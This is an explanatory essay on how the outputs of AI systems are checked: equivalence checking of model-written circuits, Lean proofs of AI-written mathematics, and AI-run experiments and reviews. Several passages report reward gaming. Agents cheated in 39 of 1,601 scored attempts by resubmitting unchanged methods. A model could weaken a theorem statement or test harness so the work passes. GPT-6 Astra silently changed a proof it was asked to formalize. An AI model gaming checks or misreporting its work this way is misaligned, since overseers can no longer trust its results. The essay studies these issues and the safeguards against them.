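A circuit can pass an equivalence check and still be large and slow. After synthesis and layout, FormalRTL's FP16 multiplier was 21% larger than an engineer's design and took 42% longer to produce a result (3.54 nanoseconds instead of 2.50). Its HiFloat8 multiplier was 37% larger and took 85% longer. Li and colleagues say other modules showed similar trends, and suggest that engineers use the verified designs as references while they optimize.

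FormalRTL provides a proof of equivalence but does not yet produce better circuits, which Synopsys's first customers got without a proof. It covers only arithmetic so far, and Li and colleagues left complex control logic for later work.

### Recovering RTL from gates

*RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model in the opposite direction, from netlist to RTL. An engineer may have the netlist of an old or purchased component but not its RTL, so the netlist serves as the reference. The model uses simulation and other analysis tools to work out what the gates compute, writes RTL for it, and revises the RTL if a checker finds a difference.

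The model could not determine from one netlist how the circuit stored an intermediate sum, so it requested tests around a likely boundary. A sum of 511 contributed 511 to the output, but a sum of 512 contributed −512. This matches a signed ten-bit number, which has a maximum of 511 and wraps around to −512 when 1 is added. The model corrected the RTL, which then passed the equivalence check.

Tang and colleagues used RTLREX to recover RTL for all 30 netlists from a 2022 design contest, the largest with 91,584 gates, and proved each result equivalent to its netlist. An earlier program, WolFEx, reported 26 successes, but its published version counts a check as passed if time runs out before it finds a counterexample. RTLREX reports such a check as unknown.

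### Splitting a proof that is too hard

A standard combinational checker proved 15 of the 30 netlists directly. The others needed arithmetic methods or a combination of proofs, which the language model helped to plan.

The model can suggest that a wire in the netlist carries the same value as an expression in the RTL, such as a × b. If a checker proves this for all inputs, the system uses the wire as a cut point. In IBM's SAS, designers rather than a language model chose the cut points. A poor suggestion can only waste time, because the system relies only on matches that a checker has proved.

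For the largest netlist, which has 830 input bits and computes a sum of 13 products, the model also designed an intermediate circuit. This circuit keeps most of the netlist's gates but rebuilds the final summation from clearly separated adders. A combinational checker could prove the two circuits equivalent because they share most of their structure. An arithmetic method then proved the intermediate circuit equivalent to the RTL, which established that the netlist is also equivalent to the RTL.

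The arithmetic method treats bits as the whole numbers 0 and 1. An adder for two bits a and b produces a sum bit, a XOR b, and a carry bit, a AND b. As ordinary arithmetic, these are

- sum = a + b − 2ab
- carry = ab

The carry counts double, so the complete output is (a + b − 2ab) + 2ab = a + b. By repeating such simplifications, the program can reduce thousands of gates to a single formula and subtract the RTL's formula from it. If the difference is zero, the circuits are equivalent. This avoids the search through long XOR chains that makes multipliers hard for SAT solvers, but it requires adders that the program can recognize, which is why the intermediate circuit helped.

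When a proof is split into cases, the cases must cover every combination of the control bits involved, and the partial proofs together must cover every output. RTLREX's checker enforces both conditions. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) still describes the use of language models within equivalence checking as relatively immature. Using a conventional checker to check RTL that a model has written is more common.

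### Equivalent RTL that explains little

Tang and colleagues also tested RTLREX on 100 truth tables with up to 16 input bits, few enough to try every input. It produced correct RTL for all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the language model RTLREX uses, produced correct RTL for 81 when given the same checker and time limit but not the specialized recovery tools. In 17 of its 19 failures, it produced no RTL. Of the remaining two designs, one was wrong and the check on the other was inconclusive.

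Correct RTL may not help an engineer understand the circuit. For 20 of the 100 tables, RTLREX found only formulas for individual bits, which are equivalent to the table but don't show a larger operation such as multiplication. Without the specialized tools, the model computed three functions with general arithmetic and then corrected the result for a few listed input values, and these designs also passed the equivalence check. Tang and colleagues had to read the RTL to decide which designs expressed the computation at a high level.

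### Hiding the reference from the model

*SpecLoop* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalence checker, EQY, to test specifications written in English. A language model reads RTL and writes a specification that contains no Verilog. The same model, in a separate role, then writes new RTL from the specification alone, and EQY compares it with the original. If the two are equivalent, the specification contained enough information to rebuild the circuit.

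If the original and rebuilt RTL differ, the system may let the model rebuild the RTL again, but it gives that step only compiler errors, not the checker's logs. A counterexample reveals what the original circuit does on a particular input, so the model could use it to repair the new RTL and pass the check while the specification was still wrong. The specification writer does receive the counterexample, since it has already seen the original and its task is to correct the text.

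In one example, the original circuit counts from 0 to 999 and has a synchronous reset, which takes effect at the next clock edge. In its specification, the model described the reset as asynchronous, meaning immediate. The rebuilt circuit therefore went to 0 while the original still held 10. Given this difference, the model corrected the specification, and the next version passed.

Chang and colleagues evaluated the specifications by having a stronger model, GPT-5 Codex, write RTL from them and then running each benchmark's tests on that RTL. On VerilogEval, a collection of small circuits, the pass rate for DeepSeek-V3.1's specifications rose from 86.5% to 94.0%. Full feedback gave the best or joint best result in nine of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, but the gains were often small, and one model did not improve at all on the benchmark with larger designs.

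A check can fail even when the specification is clear, because the model may misread it. A pass can also be misleading when the model wrote the specification, because it may interpret its own ambiguous wording as intended where another reader would not.

### A rewritten circuit in Google's chips

Chip makers have begun to use model-written changes in products. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025) uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores the results automatically and builds on the best ones. One of its tasks was to reduce the area and power of an arithmetic circuit in the TPU, Google's chip for AI calculations. Engineers had already optimized the circuit heavily.

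AlphaEvolve rewrote the Verilog to remove some unnecessary bits. The announcement doesn't show the circuit, but a sum of four 8-bit numbers illustrates the idea. The sum is at most 1,020, which fits in ten bits. If the circuit uses eleven, the top one is always 0, and removing it changes no result.

Google DeepMind said AlphaEvolve's Verilog rewrite had to pass "robust verification methods" and that an upcoming TPU would include it. TPU designers also confirmed that it was correct. The company did not specify the methods, so we can't tell whether they included an equivalence check, although the old Verilog would have been an obvious reference for one. The AlphaEvolve paper acknowledges that synthesis tools later in the process independently found the same improvement, so the rewrite may have made little difference to the finished chip.

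Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, said it had proposed a "counterintuitive" but efficient circuit that was built into the chip. He did not say whether this circuit was the 2025 rewrite or how engineers had checked it.

### When the reference is wrong or missing

All of these systems depend on the reference being correct. *Verify the Verifier* (2026) found contradictions between documentation and RTL in designs that served as references. According to the documentation for one of them, a random number generator called CSRNG, the design signals that a request is complete once software has read all the requested bits. The RTL sends the signal as soon as it has generated them. If this RTL is the reference, an equivalence checker will reject a new design that follows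 the documentation and accept one that signals too early.

Benchmarks have similar faults. *GateTruth* (2026) reports that the reference design for a divider in the RTLLM benchmark fails the benchmark's own tests. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) finds that these tests require a signal that the specification never mentions, so a model that follows the specification can't pass. *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (2026) proposes resolving ambiguities in a specification before a model writes code.

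Early in a project there may be no reference. *NoTB* (2026) suggests asking language models from different developers for the same circuit and comparing their designs with a sequential equivalence checker. In an experiment with 78 tasks, the method covered only 27% of the tasks. Designs on which all four models agreed were correct 94.7% of the time, and the rest were wrong even though the checker had proved the four versions equivalent.

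## AI-written mathematics: proofs that software can check

A proof written in a formal language resembles a netlist more than any other research output does, because a program can check it against an exact statement of what it should prove. In 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results from its language models, with formal proofs for some of them.

### How Lean checks a proof

OpenAI used Lean, a proof assistant like Rocq and HOL4. A theorem in Lean consists of a formal statement followed by a proof:

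```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line states that for any two propositions p and q, if p ∧ q is true (∧ means "and"), then q ∧ p is also true. The assumption that p ∧ q is true is named `h`.

The second line is the proof. In Lean, a proof of "p and q" is a pair: a proof of p and a proof of q. `h.right` extracts the proof of q, `h.left` extracts the proof of p, and the brackets join them in the new order. If the author had written `⟨h.left, h.right⟩`, Lean would reject the proof because it has a proof of p where a proof of q is required.

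Lean accepts a proof only after a small program called the kernel has checked it. Long proofs are tedious to write in the kernel's language, so people use commands that search for the steps automatically, or leave the work to a language model. Either way, the result must be a complete proof in that language, and the kernel checks every step by the same rules. A bad search program or model may fail to find a proof, but it can't get a wrong one accepted unless the kernel has a fault. The programs that check a SAT solver's record of its proof work on the same principle.

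A Lean file can run without errors and still leave something unproved. The keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing step, and Lean only prints a warning. An author can also declare an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Readers therefore have to check for both. When OpenAI released ten results in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that the accompanying Lean files contained no `sorry`.

A model told to produce a working file could also make the theorem easier by changing its statement. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, recommends keeping the statements in a separate directory and using the programs SafeVerify and Comparator to check the finished proofs against them.

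### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from a test of the model on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts have a Lean proof. If each family counts as one main result, about 156 have a Lean proof and the other 216 have only written arguments. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data, not polished papers, and said some results without a formal proof could be flawed.

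The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). A sign error would stop a formal proof because the kernel would reject the invalid step.

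Mathematicians are divided about the rest. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the proofs without a Lean version. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era for mathematics.

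Confirming a result takes much longer than refuting one, which can take a day. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that experts typically review a major result for months or years before the field accepts it. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings.

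OpenAI involved outside experts earlier when it announced three more results on 26 October. One is an alleged disproof of the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis implies that no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem (a SAT problem with three variables per clause) in less than exponential time. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists, two of whom helped develop the hypothesis in 1999, are checking the disproof and asked OpenAI to publish the text and the Lean version immediately. If the disproof is right, equivalence checking also has a faster worst-case method, at least in theory, because the Tseitin encoding turns a comparison of two circuits into a 3-SAT problem.

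Another of the three results concerns Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the foundation of particle physics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Nobody else can check the proof until it is published.

### A proof about nothing

The kernel decides whether a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't decide whether that statement means what the mathematician intended.

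Suppose a and b are whole numbers, neither of them negative, and a − b is negative. Then a² is less than b². This is easy to prove by hand: a is smaller than b, so a² is at most ab, and ab is less than b². Here is a faulty version in Lean:

```lean
theorem squares (a b : Nat) (h : a - b < 0) : a * a < b * b :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero (a - b))
```

`Nat` is Lean's type for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It has no negative numbers, so Lean sets a − b to 0 whenever b is larger than a. For example, 3 − 5 is 0. The hypothesis `a - b < 0` is therefore false for all a and b.

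The proof uses nothing else. `Nat.not_lt_zero` is a library theorem that no number of this type is less than 0, which contradicts the hypothesis. `absurd` then derives the conclusion, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. The kernel accepts the theorem, although the proof says nothing about squares. The same proof also works for the opposite conclusion:

```lean
theorem opposite (a b : Nat) (h : a - b < 0) : b * b < a * a :=
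  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero (a - b))
```

Both theorems are valid, but neither applies to any actual numbers. The earlier AMD example had the same fault. A constraint limited the equivalence check to a register value that never occurs, so the check passed a netlist that was wrong for every value the register actually takes.

The right repair is to keep `Nat` and write the hypothesis as `a < b`. The more obvious repair, replacing `Nat` with `Int`, makes subtraction work as expected because `Int` includes negative numbers, but it also makes the theorem false. If a is −3 and b is 1, a − b is negative, but 9 is not less than 1.

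A reader can detect impossible hypotheses by trying an example. The numbers 3 and 5 should satisfy the hypothesis but don't in the faulty version. This test can miss a hypothesis that can be satisfied but is too strong. If the statement also required b to be at least twice a, 3 and 7 would satisfy it, but the theorem would cover fewer cases than the author intended.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's most famous claim shows how much can depend on one condition in a statement. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids such as water and air. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for deciding whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had proved such a flow can break down if a smooth external force acts on the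 fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a written proof and a Lean version.

In the theorem, the fluid starts at rest and its total energy stays bounded, but its highest speed grows without limit as time approaches 1. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) confirms that this addresses two of the four alternatives in the official problem. The proof does not address the other two, which concern a fluid with no external force and are what most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem.

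The difficult part is keeping the force smooth. Without that condition, we could choose any incompressible flow whose speed becomes infinite at time 1, put it into the equations and call whatever is left over the force. OpenAI's proof starts with a collapsing vortex that almost satisfies the equations. It then adds rapidly oscillating pulses that cancel most of the error, and repeats this correction until the remaining force is smooth even at time 1, as Lei and Ren (2026) explain in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*.

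If the Lean statement required a smooth force only before time 1, the easy solution would satisfy it and the kernel would accept the proof. Mathematicians therefore have to compare the Lean statement with the claimed theorem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* lists this comparison as part of a review that was still incomplete in September.

### The paper and the Lean proof differ

Even a correct formal statement doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this with a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, where they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a false proof and asked for the proof in Lean.

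The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without noting the change. Its Lean proof passed, but it did not verify the original argument.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and found at least two mismatches:

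- The paper bounds the first m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The Lean version needs m + 5, so it proves a weaker estimate.
- A bound on the effect of pressure has a different formula in Lean, which the code derives by a different argument.

The first difference may be harmless, since the functions have derivatives of every order. But the kernel has not checked the estimate that the paper states. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code doesn't show the paper to be right, not that the paper is wrong.

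They attribute this to the model revising its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it, a test that doesn't reward following the paper. If the paper contains an error, the model has to depart from it to succeed.

They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no program can do for every case. This result is about the worst case, so we can't infer from it how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong. Equivalence checking is also hard in the worst case, yet checkers succeed on most netlists.

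Hindustan Times reported that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore better supported than the paper. Official recognition is still a long way off because the Clay Institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?*. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

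### A reference written afterwards

The formal statement plays the part of the reference and the kernel the part of the equivalence checker, but there are important differences:

| | Synthesized netlist | AI-written proof |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | RTL, which exists before synthesis | Formal statement, often written after the informal proof |
| Checker | Has to search for a proof or a counterexample | Only has to follow a proof it receives |
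| No verdict | The search runs out of time | Nobody has produced a formal proof yet |
| What people use afterwards | The netlist that passed | Often the written paper, which the kernel never read |

RTL has usually been through weeks of simulation by the time a checker uses it as the reference, and the synthesis tool had to work from the same text. Both facts make it hard for the reference to change to match the tool's output. A formal statement that a model writes after the proof lacks these safeguards. The model may write a version that happens to be easy to prove, as FormalRTL's model could have done when it wrote the harness for its own RTL.

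Mathematicians can restore the usual order by formalizing a problem before anyone solves it. Google's Formal Conjectures project collects open conjectures stated in Lean. The research organization Epoch AI drew 50 of the 68 problems in a recent benchmark from this collection, so those statements existed before the AI systems being tested tried to prove them.

The last row of the table has a precedent in Synopsys's DesignWare library, where Formality's proof did not cover the version of a component that customers had simulated. Similarly, the kernel checks the Lean proof, but mathematicians read, teach and build on the paper. This matters less to someone who needs only the theorem. But later work often borrows a lemma or technique from the middle of a proof, where the paper and the Lean code may disagree.

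### What formalization costs

Language models have made formal proofs much faster to write. OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes proof and another 17 to formalize and verify it, NDTV Profit reports, so this stage added about a fifth to the time. Writing Vericert and its proof by hand took far longer. OpenAI reported its times itself, and they depended on computing resources that few mathematicians have. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* quotes a guess of about $1 million for OpenAI's computing costs, while two rival mathematicians estimate about $15 million, according to Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse”?*. OpenAI has not published a figure.

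It is less clear how often a model gets the statement wrong. Epoch AI used AI to formalize the 18 problems in its benchmark that Google's collection lacked. All 18 passed an initial review, but Epoch AI warned that its staff were not Lean experts and that errors might remain. Even if all 18 are correct, the sample is so small that we could be 95% confident only that the error rate for such statements is below about 15%, assuming the 18 are independent. The statements were also fairly simple, so the rate for research in a more technical field could be higher.

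Even a 2% error rate in the theorem statements would leave about three of OpenAI's roughly 156 formalized results with a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Lean's output would not identify them.

Someone who knows both Lean and the subject therefore has to read each statement and every definition it depends on. That is still far less reading than the proof would require. The Navier–Stokes paper has 166 pages, while its main theorem fits in a paragraph. If a result has no formal version, the expert has to read everything. Writing about an earlier set of research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review.

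The average result in the October release took the equivalent of about three hours of computing with ChatGPT Pro. If a specialist needs a 40-hour week to check one written proof, checking takes about 13 times as long as producing it. At that rate, one specialist would need more than four years to check the about 216 results without a Lean proof.

Even when software checks a proof perfectly, people still have to understand it. Lei and Ren claim no original mathematics, but the second part alone of their explanation of the Navier–Stokes proof is more than 100 pages long. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, told a meeting at the Royal Society in October that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

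People also have to decide which results deserve that effort. A chip company orders a netlist because it needs the chip, so it considers whether the work is useful before the work begins. Infobae reports that several mathematicians told Scientific American they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions its model answered, because the questions were so specialized or ran against what experts believed. They suspected the model had posed the questions itself.

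## AI-run experiments and papers: research output without a reference to compare against

An equivalence checker compares a netlist with its RTL, and Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, but most empirical research has no such reference because nobody knows the right answer before the work begins. If an AI system runs the experiment and writes the paper, someone has to judge whether the data suited the question and whether the results support the conclusion.

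### Two questions from unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) chose two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. An AI agent, a language model that can run programs and carry out a long task by itself, worked on the central question of each paper. The original authors, who already knew the question in depth, then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

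The first question was whether researchers can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The second concerned models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data. Their accuracy can drop without warning when new data differs from the examples they work from. The agent had to design a detector that raises an alarm when accuracy drops but ignores harmless changes in the data.

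Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to GPUs. They searched the literature, repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of the study's collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors, but people had to step in for only one error, a bug in the software that ran the agents. People also extended the deadline by a day and asked for more readable versions of the papers.

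The original authors rejected both papers, scoring the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6.

In the personality paper, the agent picked five traits, such as cheerfulness and verbosity, and trained models on text that displayed each trait. It then measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list. David Africa, one of the original authors, objected that this measure may be circular. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words, even if its behavior hasn't changed in any deeper way.

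The other agent tested several signals from inside the model, found that none worked as a detector, and concluded that no such signal could beat methods that ignore the model's internals. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed this paper, called the step from a few failed attempts to a general conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests, and used less than half of their model budget.

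Kirgis and colleagues say such grading takes an expert days, which is why they studied only two papers. The reviewers had already spent months on the same questions, so few other people could have judged the papers as well as they did.

The study has limits. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The core team also discloses that it thinks runaway self-improvement of AI is unlikely to be imminent. Another run on the detector question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had most of the same problems, but two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail. Newer models may also do better. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews, so readers can judge the objections themselves.

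### What the partial checks can decide

Rerunning an experiment's code can show whether it produces the numbers in the paper, which exposes invented results, copying errors and missing steps. The agents provided code for reproducing their results, so this check takes little effort. But a rerun of the personality experiment would count the same words from the same list, so it would confirm the numbers without showing that they measure personality.

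Reanalysis means applying a different calculation to the same data. The agent working on the detector thought for a time that tests on a second model had reversed its negative finding, until it checked the statistics and found an error. A reanalysis of the personality data could replace the word lists with another measure and test whether the traits still appear. However, reanalysis can't make up for unsuitable data, and both agents relied largely on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets.

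Replication on new data tests whether a finding holds beyond the original sample. The second agent also proposed a detector that used only the model's predictions. Its score, the probability that it gives a harmful change a higher alarm value than a harmless one, was 0.76 on artificially altered data but 0.60 on real data. Guessing would score 0.5, so the detector lost more than half of its advantage on real data.

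A replication can also succeed for the wrong reason. If another team trained new models on cheerful text and counted cheerful words, it would probably get the same result, because the new experiment would use the same circular measure.

Expert reviewers can address questions these checks leave out, such as whether the experiment was worth doing and whether its result is new. Nguyen recognized that the agent's detector was either identical to one published method or part of another. He also noticed that the paper described the detector in two incompatible ways.

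But expert judgments vary, and most reviewers know less about a paper's question than Africa and Nguyen did. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second round of review. NeurIPS doesn't ask its reviewers to verify every line.

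This inconsistency is easier to exploit when papers cost little to produce. Suppose a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance. Someone who submits 20 such papers has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting at least one accepted, and can announce that one without mentioning the others.

### Code review when output doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a mid-sized software company's records to show what can happen when AI increases the amount of work that people have to review. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged, with the help of AI. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it.

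The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end, developers wrote 2.09 times as many pull requests as before the target.

| Measure | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
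| Share with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

AI tools may not explain the whole increase, because developers chose when to start using them and other things changed at the company during the same months. The main estimate from He and colleagues is that AI raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level, but one of their stricter methods gives about 1.14.

The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

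The table understates how much code went without human review, because the total number of pull requests was also growing. Before the target, about 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. By the end, the time that previously produced 100 pull requests would have produced 310, and about 99 of those would have had no human review, nine times as many as before.

When people did review pull requests, the reviews took longer. After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the final decision than other pull requests by the same developer in the same month. Before output rose, nine out of ten pull requests with written human comments were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026.

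He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow merged AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. But both measures count only problems that someone noticed, and people were reading less of the code. They also can't show whether the code will be harder to maintain.

The speedup formula for synthesis needs the shares of working time spent writing and reviewing. These figures don't give those shares, because the study measured completed pull requests and how long they waited.

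Researchers may get even less warning of errors than this company did. Faulty software often crashes or annoys a customer, and the team can then undo the change, but a false research finding may cause no visible trouble until someone tries to build on it.

### Research with a measurable target

AI agents have done better when people decided in advance how to score the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in language models, including deception, flattery and help with harmful requests.

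For each behavior, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that failed to produce acceptable papers for Kirgis and colleagues. In that study the agents had to decide what evidence would answer the question, whereas here people had already decided by choosing three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for each behavior.

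The score on one benchmark was the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

fraction = (score after training − score before) / (best possible score − score before)

If a model improved from 40% to 70%, the fraction was 0.3 / 0.6, or 0.5. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these fractions, which penalizes uneven results. For example, a method that achieves 0.5 on two benchmarks and 0.04 on a third has an ordinary average of about 0.35, but a geometric mean of ∛(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.04), or about 0.22. A method that failed to improve the model's score on one of the benchmarks scored zero overall.

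Chen and colleagues took several precautions against misleading scores. The agents never saw the test questions. The researchers disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Each agent had to describe its method before it saw any results, and a monitoring program rejected the method if the code did something materially different. These last two rules reduce two problems from AI-written mathematics, where a model can write the formal statement after the proof and the paper can differ from the Lean code.

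The most important safeguard was a further benchmark hidden from the agents. The top-scoring method for each of the ten behaviors improved the model on this benchmark too. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in simulated conversations they reduced the bad behavior in almost every comparison.

The hidden test matters because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per behavior. If all 150 were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the best score would be about five points too high on average. The hidden test avoids this bias because the agents didn't use it to choose their methods.

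The same bias affects a comparison with people. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviors for which experienced researchers submitted ideas. But the 28 researchers had at most eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest.

Even a good score covers only ten known problems and a few abilities, and the researchers didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. Some failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days, which a short experiment can't reproduce. If nobody has written a benchmark for a problem, the agents have no score to improve.

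Agents can also raise a score without improving the method. Chen and colleagues identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score through random variation. None of the 39 became a reported result. The count includes only cheating that the monitors recognized. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, and it was also the monitor that approved the code and the final judge of suspected cheating.

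### When the benchmark is wrong

A benchmark score is only as reliable as the reference answers used to compute it. Experts wrote and vetted the very difficult mathematics problems in FrontierMath, but an update on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

Such errors can hide a model's real ability. If the answer key is wrong for 20 problems out of 100, a model that solves every problem correctly will score only 80%. An agent that improves a method by trial and error might discard a correct version because it scores lower than a faulty one. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the corrected FrontierMath showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical abilities.

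Checking the answers is a large job because a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, the hardest take days, and 338 problems remain in the corrected set. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flagged errors were real, but planned a thorough human review before releasing new scores.

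### What AI reviewers find

AI reviewers can make valid criticisms that human reviewers miss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature and related journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. At that rate, about two in ten such criticisms would be wrong, and someone would have to check them to find the errors.

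Three AI reviewers together covered 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticized, but made only 46.3% of the same specific criticisms. The AI reviewers also agreed with each other much more than people did:

| Pair of reviewers | Overlap in specific criticisms |
|---|---|
| Two humans | 3.4% |
| One human and one AI | 5.1% |
| Two AI reviewers | 20.9% |

A second AI reviewer therefore adds fewer new points than a second human would. The overlap doesn't prove that AI reviewers miss the same errors, since two reviewers who found every error would also agree often.

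The organizers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, tried AI reviews alongside human ones and surveyed authors and reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. But 49.4% thought the AI had overlooked points that a human would probably have caught, while 14.0% disagreed. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

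None of these percentages measures the detection rate, which is the share of a paper's errors that a reviewer finds. If a reviewer points out two of a paper's ten errors and makes no other criticisms, all of the reviewer's criticisms are correct, but the detection rate is 20%.

In Kirgis and colleagues' study, AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents had set up their own AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. It warned, for instance, that six failed signals did not prove that no signal could work. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. Testing whether the AI reviewer could recognize good research would require good papers too.

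The agents also made poor use of the reviews. The most serious criticisms appeared among many minor ones, and the agents usually responded by adding qualifications instead of redesigning the experiment. Both agents gave too much weight to a more lenient AI reviewer's recommendation to accept early drafts. An engineer can resolve a disagreement between two equivalence checkers by simulating the counterexample, but there is usually no such test when two reviewers disagree about a research design.

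### Can AI take over the checking?

Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, expects that AI will eventually write papers and other AI systems will review them. One author can now produce more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference committee can read in a review cycle. Human reviewers have also treated clear, thorough writing as a sign of careful work, but this no longer helps when anyone can generate such writing. Kostakos therefore proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing.

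There is some evidence that this could work. Finding a fault in a paper can be easier than doing the research properly, and the AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study identified faults that the agents couldn't fix. The FrontierMath review suggests that AI can find errors that human experts missed. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI was reviewing more pull requests than people were by the end of the study.

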